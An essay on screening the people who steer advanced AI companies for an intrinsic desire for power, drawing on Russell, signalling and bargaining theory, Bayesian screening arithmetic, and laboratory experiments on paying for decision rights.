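# Screening for power-seeking motives among people who will steer advanced AI

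## What is being screened for, and why it is hard to see

Screening for power-seeking motives means trying to find out, before a person gains or keeps a position of great influence, whether they want that influence for its own sake. Boards and electorates have always faced some version of this problem. It matters in artificial intelligence because a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The people who run these companies, perhaps a few hundred in all, could gain more influence than any ordinary business career would give them.

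### Who steers advanced AI

Founders decide whether a company exists and who will control it. OpenAI's founders fell out over control in 2017. One of them, Musk, had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he later started a rival company. He explained in June 2025 that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the remark in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

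Chief executives set the pace of AI development by deciding how much computing power to buy and when a model is ready for release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects companies like his to slow their releases so that controls can catch up with capabilities, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). But chief executives' authority is limited. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down tomorrow, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might well replace him.

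Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. *The New Yorker*'s *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026) recounts that in the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent secret memos to three other board members. They had spent weeks discussing whether Altman, the chief executive, and his deputy Greg Brockman were fit to run the company. The board dismissed Altman that November, but he was back within days, so directors can have much less power in practice than on paper.

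Senior researchers have less formal authority, but they know things that nobody else at their company knows, and they influence how everyone else measures the technology. In the autumn of 2026, while AI companies were discussing a coordinated slowdown, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick for it (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). The choice of yardstick affects which systems count as too powerful. Researchers can also leave and compete, as Sutskever did when he founded Safe Superintelligence.

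### Power as a means and power as an end

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *Power* (1938) that everyone who has any desires loves power in its widest sense, which is the wish to be able to produce intended effects on the world. Someone who loves a neighbour, for example, will want the power to make that neighbour happy. Everything else here depends on his distinction between people who want power as a means and people who want it as an end. The first group start with some other desire and then look for a position from which to satisfy it, while the second start by wanting the position and pick whatever objective seems most likely to secure it.

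Suppose two neighbours stand for chair of a residents' association, both promising to get the roof repaired, and the landlord repairs it the week before the vote. The first candidate wanted the roof repaired, so she withdraws with relief. The second stays in the race and starts campaigning about parking.

The *intrinsic power motive* is the desire for influence over others for its own sake, whatever one does with it. *Instrumental power-seeking* is wanting influence as a means to another end, good or bad. A chief executive who wants control of a company in order to enrich a family or impose a religion is seeking power instrumentally. A screen for the intrinsic motive would pass this person, which is correct by its own definition, because it does not test for good character.

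One reason to single out the intrinsic motive is that it has no natural stopping point. Someone who wants power only to get a roof mended can stop once it is mended. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), Russell called love of power insatiable and said that the experience of power greatly increases it. His evidence was anecdotal (he cites well-to-do ladies before 1914, whose pleasure in ordering servants about grew with age), but if he was right, a modest taste for power at the time of appointment is a poor guide to its strength ten years later. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025), which describes an experiment to measure the motive, raises a related worry that people who value an office for itself may hold on to it even when the other rewards are small.

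### Motives that resemble it

Russell's lecture also helps distinguish love of power from similar motives. Greed, which he calls acquisitiveness, is limitless too, but it is a wish for goods or the title to them. He had taken in two Estonian girls who had nearly starved in a famine. Though they now had plenty to eat, they spent their free time stealing potatoes from nearby farms and hoarding them.

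Vain people are easy for screeners to spot because they want to be looked at, but people who love power may be harder to spot. Russell separated glory from power with two examples. The King of England has more glory than the Prime Minister but less power, and film stars had enormous glory, yet the Committee for Un-American Activities, a congressional body with none, had power over them. Someone who avoids interviews and lives simply has shown little vanity or greed, but screeners can't tell from this whether that person wants power. Rivalry is a separate motive. Russell thought many people would cheerfully accept poverty if it ruined a competitor, and an AI executive who cannot bear to lose to one particular person might behave for years exactly like one who wants to rule.

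Cruelty is closely related to wanting power for its own sake. Russell argues that people show their power by making others do what they would rather not do, so a boss who loves power gets more satisfaction from refusing a request for leave than from granting it. But a patron who delights in handing out favours, and in being the only person who can, also wants power for its own sake, without any wish to hurt. Some people have proposed testing leaders for what psychologists call "dark traits" (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sometimes sadism), but such a test might identify the boss and miss the patron.

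The ambition to do good is the hardest motive to separate from the love of power, because the same person so often has both. Russell says a reformer may love power as strongly as a despot, and he thought it a complete mistake to decry the love of power altogether, since much scientific work comes from it. In his view, most politicians love power and also have a real preference for one side, and they put that preference first. When he looked for a pure case, he settled on Baron Holstein, who controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906, lived in a slum, declined every invitation to court and held secrets with which he could blackmail the Chancellor. But Russell also reports that Holstein used the blackmail merely to get the foreign policy he preferred, which is power as a means under the 1938 definition, so Holstein is not a pure case.

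### Why the race hides the motive

The leader of an AI company may try to win the race to superintelligence in order to save the world or to rule it. A leader who wants to save it reasons that somebody will build superintelligence, that the other contenders are careless or worse, and that getting there first is safest. Leaders with either motive look alike from outside because they raise the same money and hire the same people.

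The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 Altman told his staff about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. The Chinese site Huxiu's account (2026) of that report, which relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting, lists them as an international regulator modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman reportedly preferred the first, opposed the third, and told staff that OpenAI had to keep its competitive edge in the meantime. These positions are consistent, since someone who sincerely fears a monopoly has reason to stay ahead until a regulator exists, but someone who wants the monopoly has reason to stay ahead too.

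A leader's decision to race depends on how much better they think the world will go if their own company wins than if a rival does, plus how much they value being the one in charge. An observer who sees a leader race can infer that the two together outweigh the downsides for that leader, but not how much each contributes. A leader who thinks badly enough of the rivals could race without valuing being in charge at all. To isolate the desire to be in charge, an observer needs a situation in which somebody else would clearly do the job as well. Gomez-Martinez and Herz create such situations in an online experiment, but they hardly ever occur in the AI industry, because each leader can find grounds for thinking the others unfit.

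Leaders may not know their own mix of motives either. *Self-deception about motives* means that a person sincerely believes a more flattering account of their reasons than their conduct supports, and leaders who see themselves as racing to save the world have a very flattering account to believe. An interviewer who establishes that a candidate is sincere has therefore ruled out little besides lying.

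A screen is therefore likely to make mistakes in both directions. If it flagged everyone who competes hard, it would produce many *false positives*, people who are flagged but don't have the motive. How many depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all candidates who have the motive. Russell called love of power "by far the strongest motive in the lives of important men". If that is true of AI executives, the base rate among them is high, but he gave no count, and nobody has one for this group.

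### What to do about it

One response is to believe the executives and not worry much. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, starts from the rivalry between Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as described in the journalist Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*. Each already has plenty of money and believes the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen concludes that they sincerely think their own victory would serve the world best, and that outsiders should believe them when they plead altruism, even though their selfish interests point the same way. If they are selfish, it is "along the metric of power", meaning the ability to get things done before others can. He does not assume that they wish to coerce anyone. This is close to Russell's widest sense of "power" and some way from the intrinsic motive. Cowen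 would like the companies, including Meta and Google, to finish in a rough tie and the market to remain highly competitive.

He also proposes tracking spending on computing power, which has kept rising despite talk of a pause. Because computing power is expensive, this is a good test of how badly the companies want to win, but it can't show why they want to, since someone who wants to save the world and someone who wants to rule it would both buy the chips.

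Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives better evidence of sincerity. The leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. Altman wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This evidence seems close to decisive against the theory that the warnings are marketing, but it doesn't explain why each of these leaders then decided that he should build such AI himself. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the same sentence from Altman, but they suspect that some founders never felt the danger they described, and that the field selected for people who could persuade themselves that going ahead would be all right. They knew many of these people at the time, but they present this as a guess.

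Another argument, familiar from AI safety forums, is that a leader's final values matter mainly if that leader wins outright and has no competitors left. Until then, what matters is whether the leader will forgo power when it conflicts with something else, such as safety or sharing the benefits. At almost every stage of the race, and especially late on, a company can gain expected power by giving up a little safety. A leader's support for safety research is therefore weak evidence when it requires no sacrifice from the company, and cases where safety conflicts with competitive advantage are more informative. How honestly a leader responds to unwelcome evidence also matters.

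This is an improvement, since outsiders can sometimes observe a refusal of power but can never observe a final value. But a well-meaning leader who believes the rivals are dangerous will also refuse to yield, so willingness to yield is a useful disposition, but its absence does not reveal a leader's motive. Final values also matter again once nobody is left to correct the winner.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not depend on any leader's disposition. They advise policymakers who accept the danger, "don't give lab heads any sway". Their reasons are mostly structural. A chief executive who stopped would be replaced, a company that stopped would be overtaken, and they think a plan that fails if Altman says no is not a real plan. They also say that the executives of the top companies, as of 2025, do not seem honest enough to make deals with. This is an opinion, based on public reports and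 on private dealings that outsiders cannot check. If a government must consult a lab head, they suggest, with low confidence, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They rank the candidates by past behaviour, and he is the only one they have seen keep his word consistently, though they note that other people were frightened enough of him to start competing companies.

Others want institutions to make motives matter less. A *structural safeguard* is a rule or body that limits what a leader can do, whatever the leader's motives. Amodei argues for such safeguards in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He admits that his position is awkward, since he lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. These companies control large datacenters and know best how to use the models, and some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He doubts that ordinary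 corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can prevent such misuse. He suggests that companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda for themselves.

Altman has also warned against concentrating control of AI. In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, he wrote of a "ring of power" dynamic around AI, a reference to the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts those who want it. He said the corrupting idea was "being the one to control AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks) and proposed sharing the technology, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* (2026). The forum essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* uses the same image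 to argue that a single successful AGI project would be dangerous. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but it concedes that scattered development may make it harder to keep safety standards high.

Statements like these are welcome but easy to make, so they do little to distinguish one leader from another. Written commitments can also fail to restrain people who seek power. Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on an OpenAI blog about restructuring free society for AI, opens with James Madison's question whether "parchment barriers" can hold against "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought they could not do so alone. For now, the leaders of AI companies have a large say in which safeguards they accept, and to that extent their motives still matter.

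Three kinds of evidence might reveal something about those motives. A *track record* is what a person did in earlier posts. A *costly commitment* is a promise or sacrifice that requires a person to give up something of value, as when a founder gives a board the power to dismiss him. An *incentive shift* is a change in circumstances that means a person must give up more to keep an earlier promise or pattern of conduct, so an observer can compare the person's behavior before and after the change.

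## Theory: when a sacrifice or a clean record reveals a motive

Economists used the example of job applicants to work out when an act reveals a hidden quality. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer can't see how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until long after hiring. A board appointing the head of an AI company is in the same position, except that the hidden quality is a motive.

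### Spence's job applicants

Spence divided what an employer can see about applicants into *indices*, such as age, which they cannot choose, and *signals*, such as education, which they can acquire at a cost in money, time and unpleasantness. If education cost everyone the same, all applicants facing the same wages would get the same amount of it, and the employer would learn nothing from it. The employer can use education to identify able applicants only if it costs them less than it costs others.

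In his numerical example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group one half, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then buy either exactly *y\** units or none. The less productive buy none if 1 > 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1. The more productive buy *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and the employer's experience with its hires confirms the rule. Education is then a *separating signal*, an act that people of one type will perform and people of the other will not.

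The same market can also settle on a useless requirement. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group and the employer asks for only 0.4 units. It pays 1.5, the average productivity, to those who have them and 1 to those who don't. Both groups now gain by getting the certificate, so everyone has one and the employer learns nothing. Economists call this *pooling*. Spence pointed out that such prerequisites can be stable even though they convey no information. If every AI company published a safety policy because investors and recruits expected one, the policies might be prerequisites of this kind.

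A signal may fail to separate two groups even when it is harder for one to acquire than the other. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter less productive workers, and three would be a greater burden to more productive workers than the higher wage was worth. A board has a similar difficulty because it can ask only for the sacrifices that happen to be available.

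Spence's job market also differs from the AI industry in two ways. Employers in his model hire repeatedly, see how people turn out and correct their beliefs, whereas a board appoints very few chief executives and may never learn what any of them wanted. His applicants also look for work so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signalling. Leaders of AI companies do have a reason, because they have been in public view for years, and some of their good conduct may be meant to build that reputation.

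*Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman 2022) gives a more general version of Spence's condition. An act separates two types of people if, on balance, one type gains from it and the other loses. The types can therefore differ only in how much they benefit. An initiation ritual that is equally unpleasant for every recruit may still deter people who plan to exploit a community and move on, because membership is worth less to them. The act may also require almost no sacrifice from honest people. A gang tattoo does a loyal member very little harm, but a member who tries to join another group could be killed because of it.

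### Two types of leader

Now suppose a board is considering two candidates. One has the intrinsic power motive. The other, whom we can call mission-motivated, wants the post only as a means to something else, such as making AI safe. Either can make a sacrifice to win the board's trust. The board can use the sacrifice to tell them apart if being trusted is worth the sacrifice to the mission-motivated candidate but not to the power-motivated one.

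A sacrifice that screens out power-seekers is much harder to arrange than the initiation ritual. The community wants recruits who value membership highly, and they are the ones most willing to make sacrifices for it. But a board's trust leads to power, so it is likely to matter most to the person the board is trying to exclude. The mission-motivated candidate values the post for what she can do with it, while the power-motivated candidate may value that too but also values having the post.

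Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to the power-motivated candidate and 4 to the mission-motivated one. If each would lose 2 by making a sacrifice, both will make it, and if each would lose 12, neither will. If each would lose 6, only the power-motivated candidate will make it, so a board that rewards the sacrifice will appoint the wrong person. Years of eighty-hour weeks might be a sacrifice of this kind. Asking for a larger sacrifice does not help unless the loss falls mainly on the power-motivated. In this example, for only the mission-motivated candidate to make the sacrifice, the power-motivated candidate must stand to lose more than 10 and the mission-motivated one less than 4.

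Competition makes such sacrifices harder to find, because mission-motivated people lose more by making them. A leader who thinks rivals are reckless, for example, would see falling behind as giving up the mission. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signalling theory to AI companies, describes beneficial development as a collective action problem in which even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices.

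### Schelling's house buyer

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes how people can gain an advantage by making a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so will not persuade the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His claim is therefore true, and he only has to show the seller the bet to be believed.

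Spence's applicants reveal traits they already had, while Schelling's buyer changes what he will do in the future. A founder who gives an independent board the power to dismiss him may do both. His willingness to agree is some evidence about his motives, and the arrangement is also a structural safeguard because the board can remove him whatever those motives are. The board needs the evidence less when the safeguard works better.

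Much of Schelling's essay is about how commitments can be undone. The seller might offer the person who took the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it. To prevent this, the buyer needs to bet with someone who is hard to reach, or with so many people that nobody could buy them all off. A founder's commitment is also weak if his own appointees can waive it, because they are easy for him to reach and likely to agree.

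Vagueness also weakens a commitment. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to countries without them. It had not worked out what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or penalised anyone. Schelling says this made the plan not very believable. A company that promises to spend "substantially" on safety, without naming a figure, has the same problem. Schelling also expected people who want to escape a commitment to look for an interpretation under which they never broke it.

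He noted that corporations have a "right" to be sued. This right is useful to them because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, since others would have little reason to rely on its promises. Where no court will enforce a promise, people may still keep it if being trusted in the future is worth more to them than what they would gain by cheating now.

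Scholars of international relations distinguish between two ways of making a signal costly, which *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* traces to the political scientist James Fearon. *Sinking costs* means giving up something at the start that can't be recovered, while *tying hands* means making a promise that brings a loss only if it is broken. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies both ideas to AI. It gives public commitments to test and evaluate models as an example of tying hands, and licensing and registration requirements as an example of sinking costs. Because tying hands requires no sacrifice on the day of the announcement, a leader who intends to break the promise can still make it if the penalty is small, and observers will learn little until keeping it requires a sacrifice.

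### Money, votes and promises

Giving away money is good evidence against greed if the gift is large and final. It is weak evidence against a desire for power, because a leader who wants power gives up only the influence the money would have bought. The gift may also increase his influence if it leads staff and regulators to trust him more and let him keep control. Baron Holstein, Russell's example of a man who loved power, lived in a slum, so a board that relied on his modest living as a sign of his motives would have misjudged him.

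Giving up votes, or the right to stay in office, is much stronger evidence, since the power-motivated leader loses the very thing he wants. The mission-motivated leader loses only to the extent that her successors would do worse, and she may even gain, since other people could now correct her mistakes. No other common sacrifice is likely to differ so much in cost between the two. (Founders who accept a lower company value in order to keep control make the opposite trade.)

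But the leader has to give up power in fact as well as on paper. A leader who expects to be reinstated within days of a dismissal, as Altman was in 2023, gives up little by letting a board dismiss him. Observers also need to ask what the leader would have had otherwise. Someone who trades sole control of a small company for a large minority of the votes in a company that may build superintelligence has probably gained influence, despite having a smaller share of the votes.

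Refusing to give up votes is weaker evidence of a leader's motives than giving them up. A loyal gang member loses almost nothing by getting the gang's tattoo, but even a well-intentioned leader loses voting power when she surrenders votes, so she may refuse too.

A promise that the leader can later revoke is the weakest of these sacrifices. The leader gives up nothing by making it, and a power-motivated leader can enjoy the trust it brings until they want to do something it forbids. The public commitments Amodei has proposed for AI companies, such as not stockpiling military hardware, would be revocable in this way unless someone outside the company could enforce them. A revocable promise can still become informative later if the leader's incentives change.

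### Why sacrifices win followers

People are often impressed by sacrifices that would not separate the two types. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in 2009 with his theory of *credibility-enhancing displays*, actions that make a person's stated beliefs more believable. In one of his examples, as Brusse and colleagues retell it, onlookers are more likely to believe someone who says that blue mushrooms are safe to eat if they see that person eating them. Looking for such displays is a sensible way to avoid being deceived, and the effect also appears outside religion and foraging. People are more likely to install solar panels when those who recommend them have panels on their own roofs, according to research cited in *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*.

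Henrich and signalling theorists ask different questions. Signalling theorists take the mix of types in a population as given and ask whether an act distinguishes them. Henrich assumes that people trust those who act on their words, and asks which beliefs and practices will spread. Suppose everyone in a church puts money in the collection plate. If unbelievers give as much as believers, the gifts would not help anyone tell the two apart, but they may still strengthen the congregation's faith.

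A public sacrifice can therefore bring a leader influence even if the board ignores it. *Religion and Morality* describes how role models who bear the costs of what they preach "secure the trust and devotion of followers", which a power-motivated leader would want. Brusse and colleagues also mention Singh and Henrich's field study in Indonesia of how keeping religious restrictions affects the way people see religious leaders. The results fitted both theories, so self-denial may have worked there as both a signal and a credibility-enhancing display.

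A display is evidence of what a person believes. Someone who eats a mushroom evidently thinks it is safe. A researcher who turns down a fortune to work on AI safety evidently thinks the work matters, but may also want to be in charge of it. A board might give more weight to sacrifices that hardly anyone knew about, since they win fewer followers. Even these are not conclusive, because some researchers explain anonymous donations as signals too.

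### The patient power-seeker

A clean record is reassuring only if the person had something to gain by spoiling it. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses this problem with a game between a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as a new employee. In each period the principal decides how much to entrust to the agent, who then either cooperates or betrays. If the agent cooperates, both gain in proportion to the amount entrusted, and the game continues. If the agent betrays, he gains more, the principal suffers a loss, and the game ends. Only the agent knows how much he would gain from betrayal. For "good" types, betrayal is worth no more than cooperating for ever at the same level of trust. "Bad" types will betray sooner or later, and the principal would prefer them to do so while little is entrusted to them.

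A bad type who expects the stakes to rise has a reason to wait. Suppose an agent gains 1 in each period from cooperating at the present level of trust, would gain 20 from betraying, and values a gain next period at 90% of the same gain now. If trust stays the same, waiting one period to betray is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so he betrays at once. If the principal is about to entrust him with 10% more, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 22 = 20.8, so he behaves well for now. With these numbers, he delays betrayal as long as trust grows by more than about 6% per period.

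Hua and Watson show that a principal can deal with this by starting small and raising the stakes gradually, which makes lasting cooperation with good types possible whatever the initial mix of types. The agents with the most to gain from betrayal betray first, because they are in effect the least patient. The most patient bad types betray last, when the principal is trusting them with more.

An experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, which Hua and Watson cite, gives some support for starting small. People who knew little about each other's incentives built trust when they could begin with low stakes and raise them step by step. But starting small requires the principal to control how fast the stakes rise, and boards in the AI industry have only limited control over that. They can delay a promotion, but the influence that comes with running a leading AI company grows with the technology,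 much faster than 6% a year. A leader who expects to be far more powerful in three years has a strong reason to behave well until then, whichever type he is.

Schelling also recommended small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then cheat. If they divide the gifts into many small payments, neither has to risk more than one payment. But this protects them only if the last step is as small as the others. If one AI company won outright, its leader's last step would be the largest, and afterwards the leader might not need anybody's trust.

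An old record is less likely than a recent one to have been shaped to impress a screener. Spence counted a service record as an index, meaning a trait a person can't change, because nobody can alter their past. But people who expect others to read their record can shape it while it is being made. Spence also noticed that some things people could manipulate are not worth the trouble. Hardly anyone would buy a house just to look like a better credit risk, so a lender can treat home ownership almost as a fixed fact. Likewise, hardly anyone would have treated colleagues fairly at a small software firm in 2005 in order to win control of superintelligence decades later. But that person also had much less power to abuse in 2005. The most useful episodes are probably those in which someone faced a real temptation and did not expect the outcome to affect their later career.

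### What a kept promise is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a board should change its mind about a candidate. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that the base rate is 20%, so 20 of every 100 candidates have the intrinsic power motive. All 100 made the same promise, and keeping it has so far been easy. Of the 20 power-motivated candidates, 14 (70%) have kept it, and of the other 80, 72 (90%) have. Power-motivated candidates therefore make up 14 of the 86 who kept the promise, or about 16%, which is only slightly below the 20% the board started with.

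Now suppose that incentives change so that keeping the promise requires a sacrifice. Only 6 of the 20 power-motivated candidates (30%) keep it, compared with 64 of the 80 others (80%). A candidate who keeps the promise now has a 6 in 70 chance of being power-motivated, or about 9%, which is less than half the board's original estimate. If the board saw the candidate keep a second promise with the same odds, and the two were independent, the probability would fall to about 3%. But they probably would not be independent, because a power-seeker patient enough to keep one such promise for the sake of a larger prize is likely to keep the next one too.

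The board may prefer to flag people instead of clearing them. Suppose its test catches 70% of the power-motivated and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. (Flagging everyone who broke the expensive promise would give the same figures.) Among the 100 candidates, it correctly flags 14, wrongly flags 16, and misses 6 who have the motive. More than half of the people it flags therefore don't have the motive. That error rate might be acceptable if a flag led only to a closer look or a stronger board, but a flag would be a poor basis for dismissing someone or accusing them in public.

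These results depend heavily on the base rate, which selection on the way to the top may raise. People who want power for its own sake are more likely to apply for each promotion, and to keep competing after others have decided that a rival would do the job well enough. If they make up 10% of new recruits and are twice as likely as their colleagues to win each promotion, they will make up about 18% of those who remain after one promotion, 31% after two, and 47% after three. Selection could also lower the base rate, if colleagues notice the motive and block the people who have it, so the direction of the effect is an empirical question.

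If the base rate among finalists were 50%, the same test would correctly flag 35 of every 100 candidates and wrongly flag 10, so a flag would be much stronger evidence of the motive. A clean result would be weaker evidence of its absence, because 15 of the 55 people the test cleared, more than a quarter, would have the motive.

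## Laboratory experiments on wanting power and on holding it

Economists can create a situation in the laboratory that rarely occurs in the AI industry, in which somebody else would do the job equally well. If a person will still give up money to be the one who decides, the most they will give up is their *willingness to pay*, which measures how much they value deciding. Other experimenters give people power and observe what they do with it. Their results are relevant to a separate worry, that a good candidate may change after being appointed.

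### A price for power alone

Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 people through the online platform Prolific in June 2023, 300 each from the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first made ten choices about the pay of two strangers, none of which affected her own pay. Option A always gave each stranger 2,000 points (1,200 points were worth £1). Option B gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that varied by round from 110 to 2,410.

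Suppose a participant picks A whenever the second stranger would get less than 1,500 points under B, and B whenever that stranger would get more. She is then indifferent between 2,000 points each and a split of 3,000 and 1,500. The split pays 500 points more in total but leaves a gap of 1,500 between the strangers, so she is willing to give up a third of a point of total pay to shrink the gap by one point. An algorithm chose each new offer to close in on each participant's point of indifference, and used the last rounds to check that the answers were consistent.

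In the second step, two new strangers would receive one of the two pay arrangements that the participant had rated equal. She could choose the arrangement herself or leave the choice to a delegate, who was another participant. Choosing had a price, which varied over ten rounds between 500 points and minus 500 (a bonus for choosing), and she had 2,000 points of her own to pay it from. She did not mind which arrangement the strangers got, so she had no reason to pay for a particular result. The choice was also private and couldn't gain her status, so anything she paid was for deciding what others would earn.

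The experimenters could find a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% paid to choose, giving up an average of 163.5 of their 2,000 points (8.2%, or about 14 pence). Another 39.8% would pay nothing either way. The remaining 18.8% gave up an average of 94 points, or about 8 pence, to avoid choosing. Men and women did not differ, but the average Mexican paid more than three times as much as the average American.

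The first step may have missed some people's true point of indifference. Those people would have had an ordinary reason to pay, because they preferred one of the two arrangements. Gomez-Martinez and Herz repeated the analysis with the 1,005 people whose first ten answers were perfectly consistent. The average payment over everyone, including those who paid to avoid choosing, fell only from 50 points to 44, so such errors seem to explain little of the result. The design does less to rule out a sense of duty. Some participants may have felt that they had agreed to make decisions and shouldn't pass them to somebody else.

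People who paid more for power put slightly less weight on equality between the strangers. The payment fell by about 33 points, less than 3 pence, for each extra point of total pay that a person would sacrifice to shrink the gap by one point. People who paid more were also more favourable to rule by the army, or by a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections, and less favourable to democracy. They scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and personality, but they were weak, so an interviewer who tried to infer the motive from a candidate's politics would often be wrong. Paying more for power was not linked to support for rule by experts, which is probably the kind of undemocratic rule that appeals most to AI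 executives.

### The Power Game

Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, used a different method to separate the wish to decide from the wish for a particular result. They had 288 students at Pennsylvania State University play the Power Game. In each round, a student could either leave herself and an anonymous partner with $12.30 each or pay a price, which varied up to $2, to set the partner's earnings at any amount from nothing to $16.30.

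A student who pays $1 and then gives her partner the full $16.30 may simply be generous. To test this, the experimenters later offered each student the same results as fixed packages. This student would choose between $11.30 for herself with $16.30 for her partner, and $12.30 for each of them. If she had paid because she wanted her partner to have more, she should take the first package. If she takes the second, she had paid to be able to choose her partner's amount rather than to increase it.

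Of the 178 students who responded to prices consistently, 27.5% paid to choose but would not pay for the packages. On average, the most they would give up was $1.08. About 48% never paid in either part, and 19% cared about the partner's earnings, including some who also liked or disliked power.

The students who paid only for power gave their partners $9.91 on average, less than the $12.30 the partners would have had if nobody had paid anything. The students who cared about their partners gave $16.04. The power-lovers' gifts also varied considerably from one round to the next, as if the amount did not matter much to them. In other tasks, where they had no extra power to gain, they behaved like ordinary self-interested people. About 55% of them always took the option that paid them most, compared with 53% of the students who had never paid for anything, so an observer could not have told the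 two groups apart from those tasks alone.

Pikulina and Tergiman then changed the game to find out what the students were paying for:

- When students could only lower the partner's earnings or leave them at $12.30, about 21% still paid for power, but only 60 cents on average.
- When the money went to a charity instead of another student, 2 of 50 paid for power.
- When the student paid but a computer then picked the partner's earnings at random, 1 of 47 did.

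These are small groups, but the drop in the last two is very large. The students apparently wanted to decide another person's outcome themselves. Having a wide choice doesn't seem to explain the result, since the charity version offered the same range of amounts. Nor does making a difference to someone, since they could do that in the computer version. If the same is true outside the laboratory, direct authority over employees may attract people who love power more than diffuse influence over the future of humanity does.

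The two experiments differ in how many people disliked power. Nearly one in five of Gomez-Martinez and Herz's online participants paid to avoid it, but only one of Pikulina and Tergiman's 178 students did. This is probably because the students had only one chance to show a dislike of power, by turning down a 25-cent bonus, whereas the online participants could show one even if avoiding power was worth less than a penny to them.

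Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let students at the University of Arizona decide how much power to buy. They could spend up to $2 in a round, and each dollar let them raise or lower a partner's earnings by a larger amount. Many bought more power than they used. Based on their choices over eleven rounds, Gidseg classed about 28% as benevolent, meaning that they bought power and never lowered their partner's earnings. Another 10% were malevolent and never raised them, 37% were capricious and did both, and 24% bought power at most once. Scores on standard personality scales did not predict which group a student fell into. The only reliable pattern was that agreeable people and people open to new experience spent more on power, so a pleasant manner is not evidence that a candidate doesn't want power.

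In another version, the students bought control over a partner's "points", which had no effect on anyone's earnings. Many spent as much on this as they had spent on control over money. Gidseg takes this as evidence that they valued power in itself, and it does rule out an interest in the partner's income. But control over worthless points is hardly power over a person, so students may spend some of the money in these games just to have something to do. Pikulina and Tergiman anticipated this problem and made students type something into the computer whether or not they had paid. Almost no students paid in their charity version, which also suggests that boredom wasn't the main motive, because paying there would have relieved it just as well.

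### Power over others or freedom from them

A *decision right* is the right to make a particular choice, not the outcome of that choice. Most decision rights at work affect both their holder and other people, and experiments on them produce different results from the Power Game.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed the best-known of these experiments for *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013). A player called the principal starts with control of a risky project and can hand that control to another player, the agent. Whoever has control picks one of two versions of the project and a level of effort. Effort costs points and equals the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The principal names the lowest effort by the agent at which she would give up control. If she answers sensibly, keeping control and giving it up are equally attractive to her at that level.

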